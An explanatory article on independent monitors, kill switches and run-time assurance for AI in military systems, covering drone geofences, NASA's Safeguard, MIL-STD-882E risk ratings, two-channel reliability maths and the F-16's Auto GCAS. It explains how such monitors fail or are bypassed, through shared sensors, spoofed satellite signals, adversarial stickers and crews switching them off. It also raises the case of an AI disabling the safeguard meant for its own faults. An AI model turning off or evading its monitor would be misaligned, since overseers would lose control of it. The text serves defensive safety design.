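# Independent monitors and kill switches as safeguards against high-consequence failures of AI in military systems

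## What independent monitors and kill switches are meant to do

An independent monitor is a device, program or person that watches an AI and can intervene without relying on it. A kill switch is any means of stopping the AI or the weapon it controls. A person, a timer or a monitor can trigger it. Engineers pair the two as a safeguard for military systems because an AI can fail in ways its makers did not foresee. Some of these failures are high-consequence, meaning they end in death, the loss of a major asset such as an aircraft, an attack on the wrong target or unintended escalation. The safeguard is there for when the AI fails, and does not improve the AI itself.

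An AI might be flying an armed drone on patrol inside a permitted area and choosing its route. Late in the patrol, the AI steers toward the eastern edge of the area. A separate unit on the aircraft has only two inputs, its own position fix and a stored map of the boundary, with no camera feed, target list or link to the AI's software. Even if nobody knows why the AI went wrong, the unit disconnects it from the flight controls when the drone comes within a set distance of the edge, and an ordinary autopilot turns the aircraft for home.

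### The three requirements

The aircraft can turn for home only if the dangerous conditions are few and recognisable, the monitor does not depend on the AI, and the crew can switch off the AI without disabling the rest of the aircraft.

A trigger condition is a stated, measurable condition on which the monitor must act. "Within 800 metres of the boundary" is one, because the monitor can check it with a position receiver and a stored map. "About to attack a civilian vehicle" is much harder to measure. A monitor that could recognise this would need its own cameras, classifier and training data, and would be about as hard for engineers to check as the AI it was supposed to guard against. Vague conditions also produce errors. A false trip is an intervention when nothing dangerous was happening, such as making the drone abandon a legitimate patrol. A missed trip is a failure to intervene when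 a trigger condition was present. Each condition adds its own chance of both errors, and the combined chance soon becomes a reason to keep the list short.

A monitor's independence depends on how little it shares with the system it guards. Many commercial drones already have a geofence, a software limit on where they may fly. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues point out in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria* that these geofences typically use the same sensors, processor and operating system as the autopilot, so when the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. *Multi-Mode Guidance for an Independent Multicopter Geofencing System* (Stevens and Atkins, 2016) starts from the same weakness. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception defeats both the AI and its monitor. Putting the monitor on separate hardware does not fully solve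 the problem, because if both systems take their position from the same navigation satellites, an enemy who fakes the signal misleads both.

NASA's prototype, Safeguard, is close to the unit in the example. It is a self-contained device for small and midsize drones, with its own satellite receiver, inertial sensors and altimeter. Before the flight, the operator loads the permitted and forbidden areas as polygons, each with a floor and a ceiling. During the flight, Safeguard keeps recalculating how far the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. It places a termination line that distance inside the true boundary, so that a drone whose motors stop at the line comes down before crossing the boundary. A warning line further in leaves room for a corrective manoeuvre. NASA (2020) reported flight tests in which a simple companion device used Safeguard's signal to end the flight,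 and the testers brought down two vehicles to collect data.

An MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned US Navy helicopter, strayed in this way on 2 August 2010, when it stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C. Dill and colleagues cite the incident as a well-known example of the hazard.

Separability means that operators can remove the AI or turn it off while the rest of the system still performs its essential functions. The drone in the example has it, because an ordinary autopilot can fly the route home. If the AI also kept the aircraft stable in the air, turning it off would bring the drone down, so the crew could seldom use the kill switch. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system does once the AI has stopped, which is called the fallback state. The right fallback state depends on the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues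 (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that a ground vehicle can stop in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop and needs something like a safe circle to fly. For a spacecraft, the fallback may be a safe orbit.

### Why learned systems create the need

Engineers verify ordinary software by comparing its behaviour with a specification, a statement of what the program should do in particular situations. This method does not carry over to systems that learn from data. Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that nobody writes a specification for a machine-learning system. Developers instead choose a data set and a training objective, and the system's behaviour follows from those, so testers have nothing definite to compare it against.

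Reading the code does not help much either. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), who work on weapon safety for the US Navy, observe that reviewers can read traditional software line by line and run automated tools over it, but neither method works on a trained model. Testing every possible input is conceivable for some designs, but it would take too much computing time for almost all of them, even small ones.

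That leaves testing on samples, which can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. Average scores can also hide faults. Kroll and Berzins describe a system that searches the sea for periscopes. Nearly all the available images show empty water, so a model could score very well overall and still miss most of the periscopes. They also describe a targeting system that its developers tested on land in a temperate zone. A navy then used it near deserts, where dust clouds are common, though they were rare in the tests. And when an enemy fields a new vehicle, an image classifier with a fixed set of categories cannot label it correctly unless the designers have provided for "none of the above". Failures like these can come without warning, because a model may do well until conditions stop resembling its training data. Larger models have widened the range of familiar conditions since Kroll and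 Berzins wrote, but they still lack a specification.

A monitor avoids part of this problem because engineers who cannot predict what an AI will do may still be able to say which few outcomes are unacceptable and to verify a simple device that prevents them. Hobbs and colleagues stress that checking the monitor does not get harder as the AI grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check each time developers retrain the AI. They add that a monitor is no substitute for having some confidence in the AI to begin with.

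A person can be an independent monitor under the definition above, but not if they see only what the AI displays. Designers often offer human supervision as the answer. Kroll and Berzins are sceptical because supervisors of automated systems come to depend on the automation, lose track of which mode it is in, tire of alarms and lose skills they no longer practise. Automation also leaves fewer people overseeing more machinery, so supervisors know least about the system when it most needs supervising.

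### Which failures count as high-consequence

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard known as MIL-STD-882E, gives the US military a method for ranking failures. Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of its worst result, and a matrix converts the two ratings into a risk level. The table below gives the 2012 criteria for people and money; the standard also has environmental criteria. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), lists an amended edition of September 2023 as current.

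| Severity | Harm to people | Monetary loss | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
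| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | $100,000 to under $1 million | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Under $100,000 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. A catastrophic hazard that unlikely still rates Medium, and only eliminating the hazard removes it from the scale.

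High-consequence failures fall mostly in the top two rows, which the standard groups together as "safety-critical". An attack on the wrong target that kills someone clearly counts, because the standard classes any unintended death as catastrophic. Unintended escalation fits the table badly. If a drone crosses a border, hits nothing and provokes a retaliatory strike, the drone itself has done no damage that the table covers, so the people who write a monitor's trigger conditions would have to add that case themselves.

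Estimating probability is the harder half of the method. For a hardware part, engineers can count past failures. The Department of Defense accepts that determining the probability that a single software function fails is "difficult at best" and that historical data cannot supply it. AI functions are harder still, because a failure rate measured in testing holds only while conditions resemble the test data, and in war an adversary tries to make them differ.

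For software, the standard therefore replaces probability with how much control the software has. In the highest category, "Autonomous", the software controls hazardous equipment and nothing can detect a fault and safely intervene before harm occurs. In the next, "independent safety mechanisms" have time to intervene. In the third, a separate person or device must complete each command, and each defined hazardous condition has redundant, independent protections. The control category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs, and the strictest level includes analysis of the code.

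Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that full checking at the strictest level would likely be impossible for an AI function, and that the most effective remedy for now is to make safety depend less on it, with a human or conventional technology as a check. But under the standard's table, when the worst result is catastrophic, adding one independent mechanism only moves the AI from the first category to the second, which still requires the strictest checking. The requirement drops only at the third category. For a hazard one step less severe, a single mechanism is enough to reduce the required checking somewhat.

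### Ways of intervening

A monitor that detects a trigger condition can respond in several ways, some of which restrict the AI much more than others.

The mildest thing a monitor can do is warn, which helps only if a person or another controller reacts in time. The Department of Defense ranks warning devices below engineered features that actively interrupt an accident, and ranks training and written procedures lower still.

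A monitor can also block a single action. An interlock on an armed drone might prevent weapon release over a no-strike zone while the AI continues to fly the aircraft. Or the monitor can limit a command, such as by replacing a steep turn with a shallower one. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters of this kind, which change the command only as much as safety requires.

Some monitors go further and hand control to a backup. In a design engineers call run-time assurance, a trusted monitor checks a less trusted primary controller during operation and overrides it when needed. The primary controller is the capable component that normally runs the system, such as an AI or a human pilot. The backup controller is the simple, trusted component that takes over. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes the basic switching rule. The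 monitor predicts where the primary controller's next command would put the system one time step later. If the predicted state is safe, the monitor passes the command through unaltered. If not, it passes through the backup's command instead.

A state is safe in this context only if the backup can still keep the system out of danger from then on, which is a stricter test than whether an accident has happened yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything but which no driver could stop in time. A vehicle moving at speed *v* whose brakes slow it at rate *a* must be at least *v*²/(2*a*) from an obstacle to be safe. At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 metres per second squared, that distance is 40 metres, so a monitor that waits until 10 metres acts too late to prevent a collision. Triggering early also has a drawback,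 since it stops the AI in places where it might have turned away by itself.

Designers must also decide when the AI gets control back. In an unlatched design, control returns as soon as the system is safe again, which suits a pilot who made one mistake. But a drone whose AI is still heading for the boundary would turn back toward it. A latched design keeps the backup in charge until a stated release condition is met.

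The last two interventions end the mission. Shutting down may mean stopping the whole machine or switching off only the AI. Military rules on deactivation are also relevant to switching off the AI. Dill and colleagues note that cutting a drone's motors may be acceptable over an empty field, but a drone near people may need a parachute as well. Destroying the weapon leaves nothing to recover, and the falling debris could still do harm. The consequences of a false trip get worse with each step, from taking a moment of an operator's attention to losing an aircraft that was working properly.

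Most of these interventions need a command to intercept, but a decision-support system only gives people information or recommendations, so it can cause harm only through what a person decides to do. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) examines such aids for air and missile defence. The risks it lists include training data that is faulty, old or meaningless, and operators who distrust the machine. People can also rely on a machine too much. Kroll and Berzins cite studies in which people followed a machine's advice more often than a human's, even though they rated it as worse. The Department of Defense also treats advice as a possible source of harm. It puts software whose display calls for an immediate safety action by the operator in the same control category as software that runs hazardous equipment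 under an independent safety mechanism.

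## Why the dangerous conditions must be few and recognisable

Developers can make an AI safer by improving it with better training data and harder tests, or by assuming that it will fail and building something simpler around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for the second approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, a report for a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

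They call improving the AI the "trustworthiness" perspective, because the whole system's safety then depends on trusting the AI. Under their own "dependability" perspective, safety depends only on parts that engineers understand almost completely. Nobody understands a trained neural network that well, so in its pure form this approach doesn't count on the AI for safety and relies on monitors, which they call guards. They accept that there are positions between the two and that a real design may rely partly on a well-tested AI. Their report argues from design principles, has no experiments of its own, and ends by recommending that engineers build and evaluate such systems.

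### What testing can establish

The monitor would be unnecessary if enough testing could show that the AI was safe without it. Bloomfield and Rushby address this possibility with a calculation that starts from the US rule for airliners. The rule requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operating life of all aircraft of one type. Together, those aircraft make 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is about one failure in a billion hours.

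If a system has run for *n* hours without failing and the testers know nothing else about it, they can claim at best a roughly even chance that it will run another *n* hours without failing. To support a claim about a billion hours, they would have to test for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the test would take more than a century.

Testing can support the safety claims made for airliner software partly because engineers have also checked the software against its specification and are, say, 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults. Given that confidence, *n* hours without failure support a claim about roughly 10*n* more. The makers also do not need to prove everything at once. A new aircraft type might need 100,000 safe hours in its first year, which 10,000 hours of testing can support, and the first year's flying then supports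 the claim for the second. The tenfold extension depends on understanding why the software works, so Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that it applies to AI, though it can apply to a simple monitor.

The calculation matters less when the target is less demanding. If an air force would accept losing one unmanned aircraft per 100,000 flight hours, a hundred test aircraft flying around the clock could log that many hours in six weeks. But the result would apply only to the model and conditions tested.

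### Multiplying two failure rates

With a monitor in place, an accident requires the AI to fail dangerously and the monitor to miss it:

accident rate = rate of dangerous AI failure × chance that the monitor misses it

Suppose the AI fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in a hundred. Accidents then happen once in 100,000 hours, which makes the combination a hundred times safer than the AI alone, even though neither part is especially reliable.

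This works only if the monitor is no more likely to miss when the AI has failed. Suppose instead that one AI failure in ten has a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as a fake satellite signal that misleads both. The monitor then misses all of those failures and one in a hundred of the rest:

0.001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109

That is about 0.00011 per hour, eleven times the previous rate. A better monitor would barely help, because nearly all the accidents now come from the shared cause. Even if it missed only one in a thousand of the remaining failures, the accident rate would still be about 0.0001 per hour. A real common-cause failure occurred in 2003, when Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft.

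Two systems can fail together even when they have no parts in common. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reviews experiments on programs that developers had written independently for the same task. The programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the usual explanation is that some situations are difficult for any program. Testers can measure how often a monitor misses failures on ordinary flights, but the chance that both systems fail depends on how often the monitor misses when the AI has already failed. That rate is hard to know, because the situations in which the AI fails may also be difficult for the monitor.

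### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for one kind of monitor. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which could shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct. It was required to fail no more than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. The secondary system was hard-wired and did so little that its engineers might plausibly have claimed it had no design faults.

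Littlewood and Rushby call such a system "possibly perfect". It may contain no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, and assessors put a probability on that. They ask how likely it is that the monitor has any flaw, instead of how often it misses. Whether the monitor has a flaw is already settled before the flight, so an AI failure during the flight does not make a flaw any more likely. The two numbers can therefore be multiplied without a correction for difficult situations:

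accident rate ≤ rate of shared failures + (rate of dangerous AI failure × chance that the monitor has a flaw)

The result is an upper limit because the calculation treats a flawed monitor as missing every time. The first term covers failures in anything the two parts share, such as a sensor.

For a shutdown system like Sizewell's, Littlewood and Rushby suggest cautious probabilities of one in 100,000 for shared failures, one in 1,000 for a failure of the complex system and one in 100 for a flaw in the simple one. These give a total of about one failure in 50,000 demands, and shared failures account for half of it. If engineers improved both systems to one in 10,000, the product of those two probabilities would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would stay near one in 100,000. British assessors commonly refuse to credit any system with a failure probability much below that, because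 they always have some doubt about whether the requirements were right.

A claim of perfection needs strong evidence. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a precise statement of what the monitor must do, a proof that the software does it, and tests without a single failure. If the monitor fails once in the final tests, the claim fails and the developers have to replace the whole monitor. A device that compares a position with a stored boundary could meet that standard. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that a learned model probably could not, because failures in such models are too easy to find. They add that methods for proving software correct already struggle with programs of several thousand lines, while modern neural networks have millions or billions of neurons. In *Modelling the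 probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, a follow-up to the Sizewell work, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues limit the simple multiplication to cases where the second system is simple enough that it could be perfect.

Engineers can still use machine learning to build a monitor if the result is simple enough for them to check. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained one in simulation for a six-rotor drone whose backup controller cuts the motors and opens a parachute. They ruled out deep neural networks for the monitor because such networks are so hard to verify. Their monitor adds up a few weighted quantities, including the drone's velocity, the wind, and the distance and direction to the nearest edge of the permitted area, so an engineer can read the weights and see what they do. A function this simple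 captures less, so the designers had to choose the quantities carefully. In their experiments, the learned monitor did better than one designed by hand.

### Choosing a condition that matches the danger

Even a perfect monitor can cause harm if its trigger condition is a poor sign of the danger. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a series of stalls on 12 May 1997. One of its monitors checked for faults in a data bus, a channel that carries readings between the aircraft's systems. The designers had assumed that the aircraft could not roll faster than 40 degrees per second, so the monitor treated any higher reading as a sign of a faulty bus. During the stalls, the aircraft did roll faster than that, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, and the main cockpit displays went blank while the pilots were trying to recover.

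The monitor did what its designers had specified, so proving its software correct would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that there is little point in demanding a near-perfect monitor if the condition it checks is a poor indicator of the danger. A condition may match the danger better on some occasions than on others, so engineers can only estimate how reliable the match is.

One recommendation is to take the monitor's conditions from the safety case, the written argument that the whole system is safe enough to use. The detailed software requirements are a worse source, because critical software usually meets its requirements and the mistakes are often in the requirements. On a drone, for example, a monitor could check that the route planner produces a valid route, but a valid route can still lead across a border. A monitor that checks the distance from the border will detect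 the danger whether it came from the planner, a wrong map in the AI or a hostile command.

### Why the list must be short

A condition like the border check covers many causes, so a few such conditions can provide much of the protection. Designers may still be tempted to add more. The table compares a monitor with 5 conditions to one with 100, assuming that each condition produces one false trip per 1,000 hours and has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a design flaw. The figures are illustrative and treat the conditions as independent.

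| | 5 conditions | 100 conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false trips | 200 hours | 10 hours |
| Pairs of conditions that could conflict | 10 | 4,950 |
| Chance that at least one condition has a flaw | 0.5% | 9.5% |

On 20-hour patrols, a crew would see about one false trip every ten patrols with the short list and about two per patrol with the long list.

The number of possible conflicts grows even faster, because *n* conditions form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. One condition might require a drone with a low battery to land at once, while another forbids it to land outside a certain area. Most pairs will never conflict, but designers have to find the ones that do and decide in advance which condition takes priority. A small team can check ten pairs by hand, but hardly 4,950. The last row matters because it is harder to argue that a monitor with many conditions is possibly perfect.

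A monitor that checks for a short list of dangers will miss every danger that is not on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an analysis that sorts US road accidents into 37 categories, only some of which automatic braking deals with. They also give the opposing view that a car can only brake or swerve in the last second before a collision, so a monitor may not need to identify which of the 37 kinds of accident is about to happen. The same reasoning applies to a drone about to hit the ground or cross a border, but not to one attacking the wrong vehicle, because its position, height and speed may all be normal.

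### False trips and missed trips

Once designers have chosen a condition, they have to decide how readily the monitor should act on it. Lazarus and colleagues made this choice explicit by training their drone monitor with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted area and a smaller penalty, *α*, for opening the parachute. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside the area, opening it makes sense once the chance of leaving is greater than *α*. With *α* at 0.1, the monitor acts when that chance reaches 10%, and many of the parachute landings will be unnecessary. Raising *α* to 0.5 moves the threshold to 50%, which reduces unnecessary landings but lets the drone leave the area more often.

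Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, but better information can reduce both. Duracz, Chandy and colleagues (2020), in *The Assurance Monitor Pattern*, describe a monitor that keeps a drone out of no-fly zones by predicting its path. If the prediction is uncertain, the monitor can take another photograph of the ground or switch on satellite navigation before it orders a change of course. Both options use power, so the monitor has to use them sparingly. Duracz and colleagues also warn that an overly cautious monitor can destabilise a drone that would otherwise have flown safely.

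False trips are in one respect harder to control than missed trips, because a monitor error alone can cause one at any time, whereas a missed trip causes an accident only if the AI has also failed. Littlewood and Rushby therefore suggest that a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw that causes missed trips may be good enough, but that the chance of a flaw that causes false trips may have to be one in a million. The stricter figure applies when a false trip has serious consequences. Designers can relax it by making the intervention milder, or by testing the monitor long enough to show that false trips would be rare even if it had a flaw.

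In military systems, balancing the two errors is also a policy question. Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, discusses a targeting system that must judge whether a white van is a threat. He argues that commanders should decide, when the system is designed, how many missed threats and how much harm to civilians they will accept. An operator who tries to overrule the system at the last moment has little time and often has no better information than the machine. Santoro would instead have operators watch for signs that the system as a whole is going wrong. His article is an opinion piece without data, and his argument is weaker when the operator knows something the machine does not, such as a radio report that the van belongs to an aid group. His argument fits a monitor with five thresholds well, since a commander can review all five before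 a mission.

Crews also have a reason to switch off a monitor that trips often. In the earlier example, the AI failed dangerously once in 1,000 hours. Over the same period, a monitor with five conditions produces about five false trips, so roughly one trip in six is real. With 100 conditions, only about one in a hundred is real. A crew that has lost dozens of patrols to false trips could reasonably assume that the next one is false too. But if they switch the monitor off, the accident rate goes back to that of the AI alone.

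Designers can also silence a monitor, as Littlewood and Rushby show with an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks. Both had known faults, and the one in charge could not send commands to the pumps. A separate, simpler unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this was probably to avoid false alarms, because the simpler unit had less sensor data. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the warning computer should never ignore the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which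 would have revealed the problem much earlier and probably without many false alarms.

### When the monitor needs AI to see

The main objection to this approach is that many dangers can be detected only by another AI. A monitor can get position, height and speed from ordinary instruments, which is enough to enforce a geographic boundary or to run the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, but not to tell a tank from a bus.

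Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that a monitor can miss a danger if it relies on the AI it is checking. A self-driving car uses AI to build a world model, a continually updated record of the road, vehicles and people around it. Conventional software can check each planned manoeuvre against that record. But if the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, the record will omit them and the check will approve a manoeuvre that hits them. If the monitor uses its own AI to look for pedestrians, engineers cannot verify the monitor either. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept strong safety claims only for systems with a monitor that needs no AI, such as a drone with a geofence.

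A guard without AI can still use simple sensors, but they provide only crude information about its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider several ways to do better, including using diverse sensors and perception software so that different parts make different mistakes. They accept that such combinations are generally more reliable than any one part, but it is hard to know by how much. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 times, both would fail together once in 100 million times if their failures were independent, but nobody can test enough to confirm that they are. Some scenes are hard for every system, and new kinds of hard scene keep turning up. They mention a pedestrian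 in San Francisco whom another car had thrown under the wheels of a self-driving car, and they doubt that any training set included such a case. An enemy can also create hard cases on purpose. Researchers have made small stickers that cause image classifiers to misread traffic signs.

Combining the sensors can introduce errors too. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The system then repeatedly reclassified her, from a vehicle to "other", to a bicycle, to unknown and back to a bicycle, so it never determined where she was heading. Bloomfield and Rushby say that Uber's method of combining the sensors was particularly poor and that developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how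 to guarantee those either. They conclude that diversity provides only weak assurance.

Weak assurance is more useful if the guards are layered. Nuclear power stations have an ordinary control system, a second system that steps in to keep the plant within safe limits, and a simple shutdown system as the last resort. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. Because of the second system, the plant seldom needs an emergency shutdown, which is disruptive and expensive.

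Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for a car. Suppose the main AI mistakes an object ahead for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple backup would detect an obstruction at the last moment and brake hard. A second AI that concentrates on safety could change lanes earlier, so the car would not need the backup. Adding this layer therefore addresses the complaint that simple guards intervene too often and too roughly, but the strong safety claim still covers only dangers that the simple backup can detect. The second AI also adds little if it relies on the same world model as the first, since both will then overlook the same pedestrians.

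The remaining proposal is to define the operating conditions narrowly and give each its own guard. In heavy traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar connected to the brakes. On a motorway, it might use cameras and conventional image software to look further ahead, and reduce speed. Another device recognises the current conditions and selects the matching guard. A system could then have a hundred trigger conditions with only five active at a time, which would keep its false-trip rate close to that of a short list. But the device that selects the guard must be highly reliable, because a wrong choice leaves the system with the wrong protection. Bloomfield and Rushby say it is "conceivable" that this task is simple enough to do without AI. The proposal is also better suited to roads than to war, where an enemy can change the conditions without warning.

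Sometimes planners can avoid the perception problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track so that it need not recognise other traffic. A military planner could similarly confine an armed drone to an area that contains no civilians or friendly troops. A boundary check would then replace much of the target recognition, for as long as civilians and friendly troops stayed out of the area.

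## Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The clearest success for a simple monitor is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to F-16 fighters in 2014. If an F-16 is about to fly into the ground and the pilot does not react, Auto GCAS takes over the controls, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. As Hobbs and Li explain in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system monitors a human pilot and contains no machine learning. It is still relevant to AI because a monitor that checks only the aircraft's motion can work the same way whether a human or an AI is flying. Hobbs and Li think this kind of monitoring, called run-time assurance, is the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers.

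Auto GCAS prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have fainted in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up or concentrated too long on a target. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* attributes about half of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) gives the same share of deaths but only 26% of aircraft losses, perhaps because that figure covers other aircraft too.

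Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned him to pull up, and his instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit reports that the student later met the squadron that had tested the system.

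### From position to pull-up

Auto GCAS gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and looks up the surrounding ground in a stored digital map. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. While the path clears the terrain, the pilot has full control. When it no longer does, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It rolls first because pulling up while upside down would take the aircraft towards the ground. The pilot gets control back as soon as the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain. According to Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*, the F-35A version prompts the pilot first and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond.

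The height needed for a recovery follows from the same formula as a car's braking distance. Suppose the aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second. Gravity cancels one of the five g, so the pull gives a net upward acceleration of about 40 metres per second squared. The descent stops after 3.75 seconds, and by then the aircraft has lost

*v*²/(2*a*) = 150²/(2 × 40) ≈ 281 metres

If the aircraft first needs half a second to roll level, it loses another 0.5 × 150 = 75 metres, for a total of 356 metres. This calculation assumes that the full pull begins immediately and acts straight up, so the real system needs a more detailed model of the aircraft. The table repeats the calculation for other descent rates.

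| Descent rate | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in a half-second delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 31 m | 25 m | 56 m |
| 100 m/s | 125 m | 50 m | 175 m |
| 150 m/s | 281 m | 75 m | 356 m |
| 200 m/s | 500 m | 100 m | 600 m |

No fixed height would suit all four dives. A monitor that acted at 600 metres would be right for the fastest, but it would interrupt a pilot descending at 50 metres per second with more than 500 metres to spare. One that acted at 100 metres would suit that pilot but be too late for the other three dives. Auto GCAS covers all four with a single condition. It acts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus its buffer. The same condition applies whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixed on a target, so the system needs no sensor for consciousness or attention.

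### Acting later than an alert pilot

Waiting until the last safe moment also keeps false trips rare, because an alert pilot will already have pulled up. To find out when alert pilots act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start an aggressive recovery at the limit of their comfort. They measured the "time available", meaning the seconds left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, and the system's designers do not count an intervention as a nuisance if it comes with less time than that remaining.

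An aircraft descending at 150 metres per second loses 225 metres of height in 1.5 seconds. In the example, a recovery that started at 356 metres would only just clear the ground, and an alert pilot would normally have started one by about 581 metres. The designers have to allow for any errors in the map, the position and the predicted path within the band between those heights.

They had good reason to keep false trips out of that band. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Pilots sometimes fly low on purpose, so they can choose between a normal setting and one with smaller buffers, which interferes less but protects less.

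The 1.5-second figure describes human pilots. An AI trained to fly close to the terrain might enter the band on every mission without being in danger, and a monitor tuned to human pilots would trip each time. Engineers would have to measure how late the AI normally pulls up, and again whenever retraining changed how it flies, but they would not have to repeat the proof that the monitor prevents collisions.

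### Why preventing collisions comes last

The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance, though they acknowledge that it looks backwards for a collision-avoidance system.

Under the first requirement, a recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable. Auto GCAS therefore does not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly or when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one manually. Under the second requirement, the system does not act during landings and the pilot can turn it off. The trigger condition and the pull-up come only after these two requirements.

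With this ranking, the designers accepted that Auto GCAS would sometimes not intervene before a collision. If a slow aircraft is heading for a hillside, the system alerts the pilot that the speed is too low for a recovery and does not attempt one. Pulling up at that speed could cause a loss of control, so the designers preferred to leave the pilot in control.

The first requirement also covers faults in the system itself. If the navigation unit wrongly indicated that an upright aircraft was upside down, Auto GCAS could roll it over and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software checks therefore look for faults in the components Auto GCAS relies on, and the system does not act while any of those components has failed.

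Auto GCAS depends on several parts of the aircraft it protects. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan, points out that the system uses data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails. This weakness is limited with a human pilot, because a computer fault does not cause the pilot to lose consciousness. But an AI pilot might steer by the same position data as Auto GCAS, so a false satellite signal could mislead both.

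The pilot's override would not suit an AI controller either. On the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller and can switch off the monitor. This is acceptable because pilots have information the monitor lacks and their own lives are at stake. If an AI were flying, the same arrangement would let a faulty AI disable the safeguard against its faults. Someone else, such as a safety pilot or an operator on the ground, would have to control the off switch.

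### Aircraft and pilots saved

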